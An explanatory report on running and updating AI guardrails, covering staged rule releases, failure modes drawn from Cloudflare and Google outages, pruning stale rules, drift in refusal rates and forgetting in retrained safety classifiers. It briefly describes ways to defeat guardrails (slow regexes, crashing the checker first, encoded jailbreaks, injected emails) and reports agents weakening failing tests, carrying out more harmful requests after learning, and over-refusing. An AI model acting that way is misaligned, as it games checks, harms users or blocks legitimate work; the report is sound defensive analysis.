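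The test should also measure how long each rule takes, because some text patterns are very slow on certain inputs. For example, the pattern `(a+)+$` looks for a run of the letter "a" at the end of a text. If the text is thirty a's followed by a "b", many common pattern-matching engines try every way of dividing up the a's before reporting no match. The work doubles with each extra "a", so thirty of them lead to hundreds of millions of attempts. A language model could easily write such a pattern, and an attacker who found it could stall the guardrail with a short message.

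These tests are needed in addition to the reference set, which measures whether the decisions are right and may contain no case that reaches the faulty code.

### Releasing in stages

CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small first group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups, pausing after each to collect data. Cloudflare already had a similar process for software, and its *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the two outages, extends that process to configuration. Each team must define in advance how it will measure success or failure, how fast the release will spread and what will happen if it fails. If a stage fails, the system automatically returns to the earlier version.

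For the office agent, the company might stop a release if any copy of the checker crashes, if checks take twice as long as before, or if refusals rise by more than a fifth compared with machines still on the old version. It should also set a limit for a sudden fall in refusals, which could mean the checker has stopped working and is letting everything through. Engineers should check the scores as well as count errors, because the old Cloudflare proxy produced no errors in November even though its scores were all zero.

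The first group must be large enough to show the fault. If an update crashes a share *p* of machines, the chance of seeing at least one crash among *n* randomly chosen machines is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The three big crashes affected so many machines that even a tiny test group would have revealed them, provided it included the right kind of machine. But suppose an update crashes only one machine in 500, perhaps because those machines run an unusual version of Windows. A test group of 100 machines would have only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. The company would need about 1,500 machines for a 95% chance.

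The group must also be varied. The December bug affected only websites with a particular combination of proxy and rules, so a trial limited to websites on the new proxy would not have revealed it. Companies often start with their own employees, whose machines may be unusually alike.

A staged release also has to make the new code run, which Google's didn't do. An operator can trigger the code with artificial requests. While rule B is on the first few machines, a test program could ask the agent to send a dummy ledger, and then a dummy merger plan, to a test address that the system treats as the audit firm's. If neither request reaches the new rule, the stage hasn't tested it.

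Files that change constantly are harder to release in stages. If a company rebuilds a file every five minutes and takes 30 minutes to release it, six newer files will be ready before the first reaches every machine. The company could start each release with the newest file and skip the ones in between. The last machines to update would then use data roughly 30 to 60 minutes old. That seems a minor drawback for bot detection, since Cloudflare says that ignoring the bad file would, at worst, have meant losing some fine-tuning.

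### When protection is urgent

The argument for releasing updates quickly is still strong. In October 2026, researchers and vendors were preparing to announce a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, that let outsiders run their own code on a server. Xataka's *PHP ha sido la brecha, Cloudflare ha sido el escudo* reports that Amazon saw an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch. Details of the vulnerability then leaked. On 21 October, Cloudflare turned on protection for its customers, including those on its free plan, almost eleven hours before the patch was announced. Many websites would have remained exposed if Cloudflare had waited for the patch.

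Cloudflare had been working on those rules with the PHP Foundation, OpenAI and the security company Wiz since the beginning of the month, and the urgent step was turning them on. An operator often has less warning, but it can test the enforcement engine with every field and rule type long before an attack, so that only the content of the rule is new when one happens.

Staging can also be quick. Crashes usually show up fast, as in December, when alerts came within three minutes, so an urgent rule could go to 1% of machines for five minutes, 10% for another five, and then all of them. At the earlier example's rate of three successful attacks an hour, a ten-minute delay would let through at most half an extra attack on average. Wrongful refusals can take hours or days to notice, because people have to run into them and complain, but the operator can keep watching for them after the rule reaches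 every machine.

A less urgent rule can run first in a logging mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking it. This is a good way to find wrongful refusals. But the engine still has to load and run the rule, which could crash it, so even a logging release should be staged.

Cloudflare concluded that sending changes everywhere almost instantly is often useful but "rarely necessary". I think the same is true for most guardrails, except when an attack is already doing serious damage and the alternative is to shut the agent down.

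### Choosing how each check fails

Even a careful release will sometimes break the checker, so the operator has to decide beforehand what should happen when it does. The November outage shows why no single response suits every case.

| Part of Cloudflare | How it failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Stopped handling requests | Websites were unavailable to everyone |
| Old proxy | Scored every request as zero | Websites with bot rules blocked people |
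| Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications | Refused new logins | No unauthorised user got in, but employees couldn't either |
| Email Security | Lost one source of data about senders | Email still arrived, with weaker spam detection |

Access failed closed, which was inconvenient but probably right, because letting people in unchecked could expose a company's private data. The proxy also failed closed in effect, and Cloudflare considers that a mistake. Going offline does far more harm to most websites than a few extra bots. The score of zero was a bad default because customers' rules treated it as evidence of a bot. A missing score should have its own value, such as "unknown", and customers should be able to decide how to handle it.

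Google plans to make Service Control fail open so that it can still serve requests when a check breaks. That makes sense for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for an hour does limited damage. It would be much more dangerous for authorisation checks, which Service Control also handles, and Google doesn't say whether those would fail open too.

A third option is to keep using the last version that worked, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If version 2 of the office agent's rules can't load, the checker can continue with version 1. It will still block access to the customer database, and only the ledger change will be delayed. This is usually the best response to a bad file, but it doesn't help if the checking program is broken. A machine that stays on the old version for weeks will also miss later rules, so it should raise an alert.

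If no working version is available, the office agent could follow a short list like this one:

| Action | While the checker is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague | Allow and log | A mistake stays inside the company |
| Email an outsider | Hold | Nobody can recall a leaked file |
| Delete or change records | Hold | The damage may be hard to undo |

The list uses only the type of action and whether the recipient is an outsider, because deciding whether a file is confidential may depend on the broken checker. Harmless files such as the canteen menu therefore have to wait along with confidential ones such as the merger plan. A hospital would need different choices, because its agent should probably send an allergy record to an ambulance crew even when the checker is down, and log the action for someone to examine later.

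Failing open also gives attackers a reason to break the checker. If a specially written message can crash it, an attacker could send that message first and then the harmful one. An operator who chooses to fail open should set a time limit, after which the agent pauses until a person has looked at it.

### Testing the off-switch

Google ended an outage with an off-switch that was built into the failed change and turned off only that check. Cloudflare's off-switch caused an outage, even though it was an established tool and the engineers followed its written procedure, because nobody had tried it on the type of rule they were turning off. An operator should therefore test the switch on every type of rule, in the real engine, and then send normal requests through to make sure that the rest of the system still works.

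The December change also wasn't an emergency. The engineers were turning off a tool they didn't need, and could have done so in stages. It would be sensible to keep the instant route for emergencies and make every routine change go through the staged one. The instant route then needs regular drills, because otherwise people will use it for the first time in an emergency.

The off-switch must not depend on the system it is supposed to turn off. In both Cloudflare outages, the company's own security systems kept engineers from tools they needed. In the November outage, many customers also couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. Google took about an hour to publish its first notice because the outage had taken down its status page. If the office agent's off-switch requires approval by email, and the guardrail checks that email,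 a broken guardrail could block the approval needed to turn it off.

People also need to know what each off switch does. Turning off rule B makes the guardrail stricter, because it blocks the ledger again, while turning off rule A lets confidential files leave the company. A switch that disables the whole rule set has to activate one of the fallbacks above, and the operator should test the two together.

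### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare gave itself until the end of March 2026 to move configuration changes to staged release, decide how each system should fail and improve emergency access. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that the work was complete. The main new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually and reverses it automatically if monitoring shows a problem. It can handle a data file like the one in November or an off-switch like the one in December. Previously, each team had to build much of this itself.

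Cloudflare says that if its bot detection system received another unreadable file, the system would keep using the old one, or let traffic through if it had none. The company also added backup access to 18 important internal services and held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April. An AI reviewer now checks all new code against a list of engineering rules, including one against the command that crashed the new proxy in November, and flags possible violations for a person to review.

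This account comes from Cloudflare, which says only that internal changes "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly. There is little outside evidence. IBTimes Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) describes complaints from users on 3 September, when Cloudflare denied any significant disruption. It also cites a tracking service that counted 76 Cloudflare outages in 30 days, but such a count can include faults that last a minute and affect one product. In late October, many websites behind Cloudflare became slow or unreachable from some places. La Nación's *Cloudflare tiene problemas de funcionamiento que afectan a media internet* reports that Cloudflare blamed recently updated firewalls from other vendors.

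Neither report describes a repeat of the November or December failure. Six months without a repeat is weak evidence that the repairs work, because Cloudflare had gone six years before November without an outage as bad as that one.

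## Retiring rules that are outdated or redundant

Rule stores grow because failures prompt people and programs to add rules, while nothing comparable prompts anyone to remove them. A successful attack or a refused email leads to a report, but a rule that has become useless usually causes no complaint. Whoever removes a rule also risks being blamed if something goes wrong, for a benefit nobody will notice.

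Some designs build in the same bias. In Slater's framework, every answer that the output checker blocks is meant to produce a new rule. If the model that writes the rules returns something unusable, a fallback adds a narrow similarity rule. Slater acknowledges that the rule store only grows, with no way to prune it. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes an agent defence that instructs its rule-writing model to return only new rules, because the system keeps the old ones automatically. The model may answer that no new rule is needed, but it isn't instructed to consider whether an old one should be removed.

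A rule set can grow more slowly as it covers more attacks. Slater's framework wrote 159 rules from the first 260 attacks and about 240 in separate trials with all 520, so the second half seems to have added only about 80. But those attacks came from one fixed collection, while real attackers change their methods. *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (2016) describes a real firewall that grew from 2,800 rules in 2013 to around 4,000 a year later.

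### How false positives add up

Slater's 240 rules together blocked 4.38% of harmless prompts. Suppose each rule makes mistakes at the same rate *p*, independently of the others. Then

1 − (1 − *p*)^240 = 0.0438

and *p* is about 0.019%, or one harmless request in 5,400. That would be an excellent error rate for a single rule. But 2,400 such rules would block

1 − (1 − 0.0438)^10 ≈ 0.36

or about 36% of harmless requests.

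This figure is only an illustration, since Slater never ran the framework with 2,400 rules. Overlap between real rules would lower it, because two patterns written after similar attacks will often block the same harmless requests. The rules also err at different rates, since text patterns probably cause nearly all the mistakes.

Slater's other experiments allow a rough check. Each one tested a different number of rules on 260 harmless prompts.

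| Rules | Harmless prompts blocked | Number expected from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1 | 2 |
| 62 | 5 | 3 |
| 159 | 6 | 8 |
| 223 | 6 | 11 |
| 240 (average of five trials) | 11 | 11 |

The last row matches only because *p* comes from it. In the other rows, blocking rises with the number of rules, but unevenly, with 223 rules blocking only one more prompt than 62 did. The experiments protected different models, and with counts this small the differences could easily be due to chance. These results can't show how quickly wrongful refusals would grow in a store of thousands of rules.

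Speed is less of a worry, because Slater expects the time it takes to check text patterns to grow in proportion to their number. Ten times as many rules would then take at most about 150 milliseconds, still much less than the output checker takes.

### What firewall audits found

Firewall administrators have managed growing rule sets for much longer. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) checked 37 rule sets, collected in 2000 and 2001, for 12 kinds of mistake. The sets had 144 rules on average, and the largest had 2,671. Wool scored each set's complexity by adding the number of rules, the number of network objects defined for them (such as named groups of machines), and the number of possible paths through the firewall. The average score was 1,121. Every set with three errors or fewer scored under 100, though two other sets that scored under 100 had at least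 six errors.

*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the earlier study with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, covering firewalls from two vendors. It checked for 36 kinds of error and used a revised complexity score. The number of kinds of error in a rule set was roughly 8 × log10(complexity) − 10, so a set with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 and one with a complexity of 10,000 about 22.

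These firewalls weren't typical, because they belonged to companies that wanted an audit and were willing to buy software for it. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), the technical report behind the second study, adds that some of the companies reportedly found their rule sets too complex to manage without better tools. Wool co-founded the company that sells the software used in that study. His counting method may also explain part of the correlation. He counted each kind of error once, however many rules caused it, so a set with more rules had more chances to contain each kind.

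The studies therefore don't show that pruning would reduce errors, though it might help by making the remaining rules easier to understand.

In Wool's first study, a new version of the firewall software had safer default settings that could have prevented up to five of the 12 errors, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. According to Wool, this was probably because companies that upgraded kept their old rule sets, including the insecure parts. Writing better new rules for a guardrail likewise doesn't fix the bad rules it already has.

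Newer work suggests that firewalls still have the problem. *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies* (2011) cites research suggesting that 15% of the rules in real policies might be redundant. *A Survey on Enterprise Network Security* (2023) still lists the slowness of rule-based firewalls as an unsolved problem, and redundant rules contribute to that slowness.

### Redundant rules and stale rules

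Software can find redundant rules by comparing the rules with one another, and removing them changes no decisions. Removing an outdated rule deliberately changes decisions, and finding one requires someone to know that the world has changed.

Suppose the office agent's rule B allows the audit firm to receive accounting records for the annual audit, and the company's contract with the firm ends on 30 April. On 1 May, rule B still allows the firm to receive the records. An employee may keep sending the ledger from habit, or someone who has broken into the old auditor's mailbox may ask for an updated copy. A redundancy test will not flag B, because no other rule grants this permission.

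Deleting B may not stop the files from going out. If the company resolved the original conflict by splitting rule A into A1 and A2, neither covers a confidential ledger sent to the firm for the audit. A guardrail that allows whatever no rule forbids would still let the ledger through, so the company has to restore the original rule A as well as delete B. An approved list of recipients avoids this problem, because rule A applies again as soon as the company removes the firm from the list.

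Regression tests can also keep a stale rule in place. VEPA can delete rules as well as add them, but Nguyen and colleagues score each change partly on past events that the old rules decided correctly. Those would include last year's emails to the auditors, which were correctly labelled "allow" at the time. If B were deleted, the decisions on those emails would no longer match their labels, and the search would count each mismatch as a regression. Someone therefore has to correct the outdated labels in the reference set before testing the deletion.

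### Subsumption tests

One rule subsumes another if it covers every case the other covers and gives the same decision. For example, rule A subsumes "confidential file, competitor: refuse". For typed rules, a program can check for subsumption field by field. Slater similarly proposes retiring a text pattern if another pattern matches everything it matches.

Comparing rules in pairs misses some redundancy. *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components* points out that a combination of rules can cover another rule completely. For example, a rule against sending confidential files to outsiders is redundant if a second rule forbids sending them by email and a third forbids every other route, though neither makes it redundant alone.

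A program should also delete redundant rules one at a time and repeat the test after each deletion. If two rules are identical, each makes the other redundant, but deleting both would remove the protection.

Deleting a redundant rule can cause trouble later, even if the deletion was correct at the time. Suppose a company deletes its rule against sending confidential files to competitors because a broader rule against sending them outside the company already covers it. A year later, the company changes the broader rule so that business partners can receive the files. A competitor that is also a partner in a joint project can now receive them, which the deleted rule would have prevented. It would be safer to record which rule made the deleted one redundant, and to check that record whenever someone changes the remaining rule.

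### Merging similar rules

One similarity rule almost never covers everything another one blocks. Each rule blocks prompts within a certain angle of a stored example. In Slater's framework, a rule with a similarity threshold of 0.85 reaches about 32 degrees from its example, and one with a threshold of 0.90 reaches about 26. The second lies entirely inside the first only if the two examples are within about 6 degrees of each other, a similarity of at least 0.995, so the two prompts would have to be almost the same.

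Slater therefore suggests grouping rules whose examples are close together and replacing each group with one rule at its centre, using the group's lowest threshold. This saves space but changes which prompts are blocked. For example, if two rules have a threshold of 0.85 and their examples are 20 degrees apart, the merged rule is centred 10 degrees from each example and reaches 32 degrees. The old rules reached up to 42 degrees from that centre, so the merged rule misses some attacks they would have caught. Covering everything they covered would require lowering the threshold to about 0.75, which would also block many prompts that neither old rule blocked.

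Merging written rules requires judgement about what they mean. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) drew one finding from each of 461 failures by coding agents and consolidated the findings into 15 guardrails. These are written instructions that the agent reads before acting, and nothing enforces them. Dai and Wang let a general rule absorb a specific one only if it restricts no additional legitimate work and keeps the specific rule's exceptions. Rules that call for different safe responses stay separate, and each merged rule keeps links to the failures it is based on.

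One of the 15 rules effectively forbids an agent from weakening a failing test unless changing the test is part of the task. Without that exception, the agent would also refuse to fix tests that were wrong.

Dai and Wang then ran a coding agent three times on each of 100 other tasks, with and without the guardrails. Every task included a step designed to cause misbehaviour. With the guardrails, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share completed successfully rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. So 15 rules can retain much of the useful information from 461 failures. But the comparison was with no guardrails, so it doesn't show that 15 merged rules work better than a longer list. They name excessive refusal as the main remaining problem, which would be expected if some of the merged rules were too broad.

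### Hit counts

A hit count records how often each rule matches. Slater suggests using it to find rules that no longer match any traffic, and claims that operators can deactivate these "without risk". This claim is too strong, as the framework's own results help to show. In Slater's test on 260 unseen attacks, 45 of the 159 frozen rules (28.3%) fired at least once, and the other 114 never fired.

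The result shows that the 45 rules that fired can stop prompts other than those that produced them. The filter blocked 178 of the attacks, or about four for each of these rules. The result shows much less about the other 114 rules. Some may be so narrow that they match only their original prompt. Others may be sound rules for attacks that didn't appear in the test. A rule that stops a kind of attack making up one in 1,000 has a 77% chance (0.999^260) of never firing in a test of this size. A few may have matched without being counted. When several rules match one prompt, the filter keeps only the last match for each type of action, so if Slater counted from that record, some overlapping rules would look unused.

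If an operator deleted all 114 rules, this test would show no harm. The other 45 rules would still block the same 178 attacks, and wrongful refusals would fall or stay the same. The harm would appear only when different attacks arrived.

Idle text patterns deserve a review because text patterns cause most of the wrongful refusals. Of the 159 rules, 90 were text patterns, and at most 45 of those can have fired, so at least 45 were idle. Keeping idle similarity rules probably does little harm.

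Rules against rare disasters are the hardest to judge by hit counts. Suppose someone tries to export the company's whole customer database once every five years on average. A rule that blocks this has about a 95% chance of recording no hits in any 90-day period, so a policy of retiring rules after 90 days without a hit would almost certainly remove it before it was needed. The output checker in Slater's framework might still catch the attempt, but a guardrail with no second check would let the export through.

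Hit counts are no better at finding stale permissions. If employees keep sending the ledger to the old auditors, rule B has many hits and looks useful. If they stop, rule B has no hits and looks harmless, even though an impostor could still use it.

Counts are more useful for deciding which rules to examine first, or for checking a conclusion reached another way. In *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets*, the researchers analysed a firewall and concluded that one rule was dead. They then switched the rule to logging on the real firewall and saw no hits for months. The lack of hits confirmed the analysis, which had already justified removing the rule.

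Switching a guardrail rule from blocking to logging isn't always safe, because it lets through whatever the rule used to block. That may be acceptable for a rule about swearing, but not for one that protects a customer database.

### Expiry dates and owners

An expiry date deals with stale permissions by ending them automatically. If rule B ends on 30 April and the audit overruns, the agent refuses to send the ledger on 1 May. This mistake is visible and does little harm, because someone complains and the head of finance extends the date.

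When a blocking rule expires too early, nobody notices until an attack succeeds. Blocking rules should therefore have a review date and stay in force until someone decides to remove them. Emergency restrictions are an exception and should lapse unless someone confirms them. Permissions should usually expire by default.

An expiry date is still a guess about when the reason for a rule will end. If the company dismisses its auditors in February, B remains in force for two more months. Linking B to the register of contracts would be better, because the permission would then last exactly as long as the register lists the firm as the auditor. This depends on somebody keeping the register up to date, but the company has other reasons to do that.

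Each rule also needs an owner who can answer questions when it comes up for review. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a system in which experts correct an agent's output by writing rules. The system records who approved each rule, when, for which cases, and which section of the rule book it relates to. A reviewer needs all of this to judge whether the reason for the rule still holds. The owner should be a role, such as head of finance, because the person who approved the rule may have left before the review.

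At ten minutes a rule, a yearly review of 240 rules takes 40 hours, and a review of 2,400 takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Owners with lists that long would probably renew every rule without reading it. An operator could limit the yearly review to permissions and to blocking rules that have caused wrongful refusals, and check the rest less often.

*Agent Gym* also proposes retiring a rule when it fires so consistently that it reveals a basic fault in the agent. Developers then build the correction into the agent itself. This makes sense for routine corrections but is riskier for safety rules. An agent that has learned not to send out the customer database might still follow instructions in a malicious email to send it, and the external rule exists to prevent that.

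### Rebuilding the rules from the evidence

LiSA rebuilds its memory every evening instead of just adding to it. It keeps every broad rule the model has drafted and groups the drafts by similarity of meaning. From each group, it uses the draft closest to the centre, word for word, and assigns it the group's combined evidence. LiSA also regenerates its local rules from all the stored cases. Kim and colleagues argue that a memory that only grew would fill up with overlapping rules and depend too much on the order in which reports arrived.

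Removing near-copies matters for written rules because LiSA shows the judging model at most two broad rules for each request, so two near-copies could take both places and leave out a different rule that the model needed. Rebuilding also takes fairly little compute. Only new reports require a language model, at an average of about 2,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per report, and an ordinary program does the grouping.

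Rebuilding handles redundant rules much better than outdated ones. Kim and colleagues don't describe any way for old reports to expire. If an operator deleted rule B from the finished memory but left its draft in the store, the next rebuild would restore the rule. Adding a correction might not work either. "The audit firm may no longer receive the ledger" is worded much like the rule it replaces, and the description of the grouping step doesn't mention keeping opposite decisions apart. If both were put in the same group, the old wording could survive.

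New evidence can also take a long time to outweigh old evidence. When later feedback contradicts a rule, VEPA withdraws the rule's authority, while LiSA lowers its confidence in the rule. The LiSA rule with 170 supporting cases had two contradicting ones. By LiSA's formula, it would take more than 100 further contradictions before the system stopped using the rule. That stability helps when a few users are wrong, but it can keep an outdated rule in use when a contract ends overnight and every supporting case is out of date.

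The experiments provide little evidence about any of this, because nothing in their design made a correct rule go out of date. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare rebuilding with only adding rules, so we don't know how much rebuilding helped.

Rebuilding could remove stale rules if the operator recorded, with each report, the fact it depends on, such as "this firm is our auditor". When the firm's contract ended, the system would exclude every report and draft that depends on that fact, and the next rebuild would leave out rule B and any other rule based only on that evidence. Such a rebuild might change dozens of rules in one night, so it needs the same tests and staged release as any other update.

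## Detecting slow drift in what is allowed and refused

Suppose the office agent's guardrail refused 3% of requests in January and refuses 5% in October, after forty small updates that each passed their tests. Nobody decided that the agent should refuse more. The rise alone doesn't show whether the guardrail is stopping more attacks or blocking more legitimate work.

### Three causes of a changing refusal rate

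The traffic may have changed because employees have found new uses for the agent or attackers have become more active. Updates may have changed the rules or weights. Or a supplier may have replaced a model that the guardrail relies on, such as the judging model. This replacement can change decisions overnight, even though the operator's records show no new version.

An operator can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. This requires a saved sample of January's requests, a working copy of January's rules and a record of January's decisions.

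| Rules | Requests | Supplier's model | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 3.0% |
| January | January | Current | 3.6% |
| January | October | Current | 4.5% |
| Current | October | Current | 5.0% |

In this example, the supplier's new model accounts for 0.6 points of the rise, the traffic for 0.9 and the new rules for 0.5. Making the changes in a different order could give somewhat different shares, since new rules may apply mainly to new kinds of request. Language models can also answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so the operator should repeat each run to see how much the figure varies by chance.

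Keeping January's requests creates a privacy problem. At Uber, Pal and colleagues keep only samples of messages, redact or shorten them, and delete them after a limited period. An operator with a similar policy could replace the names and figures in its January sample with invented ones and keep that version.

Sangfor also looks for changes in traffic directly. A program measures how far each conversation is in meaning, on average, from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps the conversations that are further away than 99% of the training examples are from their own neighbours, and groups them by subject. Once a group has 30 conversations, the security team decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how people use the system, or noise. This method can find harmful messages that look like ordinary text, but an attack seen only 20 times would never reach the team.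 Ming and colleagues say that Sangfor still learns of new harmful subjects mainly through customers.

### How reporting sets the direction of drift

Pal and colleagues warn that a refusal rate isn't an error rate. Measuring errors requires knowing which decisions were wrong, and most self-updating guardrails learn this from reports that cover one kind of mistake much better than the other.

Suppose the guardrail wrongly refuses 20 requests a month and wrongly allows another 20. Employees report half of the wrongful refusals but notice only one in twenty wrongful permissions. The loop then receives ten reports that call for loosening and one that calls for tightening. As it adds exceptions, wrongful refusals become rarer and wrongful permissions more common. If each report has the same effect on the rules, the drift stops when

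0.5 × wrongful refusals = 0.05 × wrongful permissions

At that point, the guardrail wrongly allows ten requests for every one it wrongly refuses. The company never chose that ratio, which depends only on what people happen to notice.

A loop that learns only from detected attacks, like the one Chang and colleagues built, has no such balancing point, so refusals could keep increasing until users gave up or someone intervened.

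The operator could correct the imbalance by giving each report of a wrongful permission ten times the weight. But a false report would then also count ten times as much, and the operator can't know the right weight without checking a random sample of decisions.

Blocked actions are also hard to judge because they leave no outcome to check. If the agent sends a file to the wrong person, someone may eventually discover the leak. But if the guardrail blocks an email to a new law firm, nobody finds out what the firm would have done with the file, and employees may send it another way without complaining. A loop that treats unchallenged refusals as correct would then count each repeated mistake as more evidence for the rule.

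The operator therefore needs people to review a random sample of refusals, using the original request and the company's records. Where mistakes do little harm, as with a filter for swearing, the operator could also let through a small random share of blocked messages and observe the results, but it would be reckless to do this with the customer database.

### Forgetting in retrained classifiers

Retraining can cause drift even if every report is correct. A neural network uses the same weights for many kinds of case, and training changes those weights to reduce errors on the training examples. If the examples cover only a new attack, training does nothing to preserve the network's earlier decisions on other cases. A severe loss of earlier ability is called catastrophic forgetting.

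*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes three kinds of remedy for forgetting. The first penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or keeps the new model's answers close to the old model's. The second mixes old examples into the new training data. The third adds new weights for each new task, which is difficult when the system must respond quickly. All three have to balance learning new attacks against remembering old ones. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that established methods have reduced forgetting but offer no formal guarantee against it.

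Sangfor uses a strong version of the second remedy, because each retraining includes the examples it has kept from every round so far. Ming and colleagues tracked six general safety benchmarks over six updates. At the end, the classifier scored higher than the original on five and 0.24 points lower on the sixth. This is good evidence against serious forgetting, although it covers only six updates.

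The choice of training examples also affects which way a classifier drifts, and learning only from mistakes can make it overcorrect. Sangfor's original classifier caught nearly all role-play attacks but flagged most harmless messages. Ming and colleagues trained a new version on the data from earlier rounds, adding only new examples that the old one had got wrong or been unsure about. This version flagged 3% of harmless messages but caught only 89% of attacks. Adding back some of the easy examples, mostly attacks, restored detection to 98% and kept false positives below 2%.

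Corrective training can also have effects that the operator doesn't measure. After the role-play update, Sangfor ran an extra stage of training on all its accumulated examples. This raised the classifier's score on every threat it had already learned, but its score on attacks disguised as mathematical notation, which it hadn't yet learned, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. Ming and colleagues could see the drop only because they later built a test for that attack and ran it on the older versions.

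### AdaptiveGuard's speed and memory

AdaptiveGuard, published in September 2025 by researchers at two Australian universities and the toll-road company Transurban, is designed to limit forgetting by changing very little of the model. Its classifier is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million weights, trained on about 19,000 short prompts. It was also trained on a separate collection of jailbreaks to tell unusual prompts from ordinary ones.

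For each new prompt, the system takes a list of numbers *x* from inside the classifier and measures how far it is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

distance = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average for the class, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together, so a difference counts for less in a direction where prompts vary a lot. If the prompt is further from both averages than nearly all the training prompts were, the system treats it as new and trains on it. This training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the original ones.

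*AdaptiveGuard* reports tests with ten kinds of jailbreak. The classifier needed between 2 and 38 training prompts to reach its best detection rate, with a median of 2. Versions of Llama Guard updated in the same way needed a median of 4. Attacks translated into Zulu or encoded in Base64, which writes text as seemingly random characters, took longer.

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on 954 ordinary prompts after each update. Its median F1 score at the end was 85%, and it varied by no more than 0.4 points during training. Llama Guard scored 80% at best. AdaptiveGuard also scored 80% when the researchers retrained all its weights instead of only the small added set.

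Those scores are less reassuring than they look. Of the 954 prompts, 640 were unsafe, so a classifier that refused everything would have an F1 of

2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 0.80

if the score treats unsafe prompts as the ones to find. The fully retrained version scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after every one of the ten attacks, so it may have been refusing nearly everything. Even 85% is hard to interpret. A classifier could get that score by missing 15% of unsafe prompts and refusing 31% of safe ones, or by catching every unsafe prompt and refusing 72% of safe ones. An operator watching for drift should track the two error rates separately.

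The main tests also restarted from the same classifier for each attack, so they don't show what happens when updates accumulate. In one further experiment, a single classifier learned all ten attacks in a row and caught 98% to 100% of them on average. But the researchers tested it only on the attack it had just learned. Their claim that it remembered the earlier ones may be true, but this experiment doesn't show it. A classifier that refused everything would also have scored 100%.

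Ming and colleagues provide better evidence that the method preserves general ability. After they used it to learn new threats, the resulting classifier scored at most 0.9 points below Sangfor's original classifier on each of the six general benchmarks. However, they gave the method Sangfor's training examples, about half of which were harmless.

AdaptiveGuard's tests used only jailbreaks for updates, and its design has no step where anyone confirms that an unusual prompt is an attack. The published detection figures imply that it flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unusual. If 1% of real traffic were jailbreaks and the detector flagged harmless prompts at that same rate, nearly four in five flagged prompts would be harmless. Training on all of them as attacks would teach the classifier to refuse unusual but legitimate requests.

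### What longer runs show

Most tests of self-updating guardrails are too short to reveal slow drift. Nguyen and colleagues ran one of the longer ones, a simulation with 20 rounds of decisions and updates. VEPA, which checks each new rule for conflicts, finished with an F1 of about 0.87, compared with 0.83 for LiSA and 0.79 for AGrail. None of the three collapsed. In a separate run of 30 rounds, VEPA scored 0.85, LiSA 0.81 and AGrail 0.80, while a language model that never updated scored 0.71. Results varied by 0.06 or 0.07 between repetitions, so VEPA's lower score in the longer run isn't evidence of decline.

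The test could easily have missed a late decline, because each score covers every decision since the first round. A system that scored 0.90 for 15 rounds and 0.70 for the last five would still finish with about 0.85. Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled the cases before dividing them into rounds, so the last round probably resembled the first, although they describe the stream as having shifting risks. The three collections they drew on contain only 3,293 cases, about two minutes of traffic for a service that receives 100,000 requests an hour.

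The feedback was also unusually fair, because it covered a random half of the cases, including those the systems had decided correctly. The simulation therefore left out one of the main causes of drift in a real company, which is that people report refusals more often than permissions.

### Agents that become less safe with experience

Agents that learn from experience have become clearly less safe in tests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that store lessons from past tasks and read the relevant ones before acting, while the underlying model stays the same. The agents learned only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites, and then received harmful requests.

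All seven models became less safe after they stored lessons. In a test of web-browsing agents, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before it had any stored lessons and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, so the content of the lessons was responsible for the increase. The lessons mostly described how to complete a task and hardly ever when to refuse one. More experience didn't reverse the decline in safety, which continued in runs of more than 800 steps.

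Adding memories of refused harmful tasks largely prevented the decline, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The direction of the drift therefore depended on the memory's contents, much as it depends on reporting in a guardrail.

These results don't show that a separate guardrail would decline in the same way, because its memory contains decisions about what to allow, not instructions for completing tasks. Kim and colleagues improved a guardrail considerably by filling ReasoningBank, one of the memory systems Zhao and colleagues tested, with corrected decisions. A guardrail whose memory was almost entirely permissions might still become more lenient, but neither team tested that.

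The decline's more direct effect is that more harmful actions reach the guardrail. Suppose a guardrail misses 5% of harmful actions, and its agent goes from attempting 37 of every 100 harmful requests to attempting 51. The number that get through rises from about 1.9 to 2.6, even though the guardrail is just as accurate. An operator that monitors only the guardrail's error rate would miss this increase, so operators should also count the harmful actions the agent attempts.

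### Comparing every version with a fixed baseline

A limit like Sangfor's, which compares each version only with the last, lets small losses add up. Twenty updates that each lose half a point would all pass, even though together they lose ten points. So a company also has to compare every version with a fixed baseline, such as January's version, and limit the total loss.

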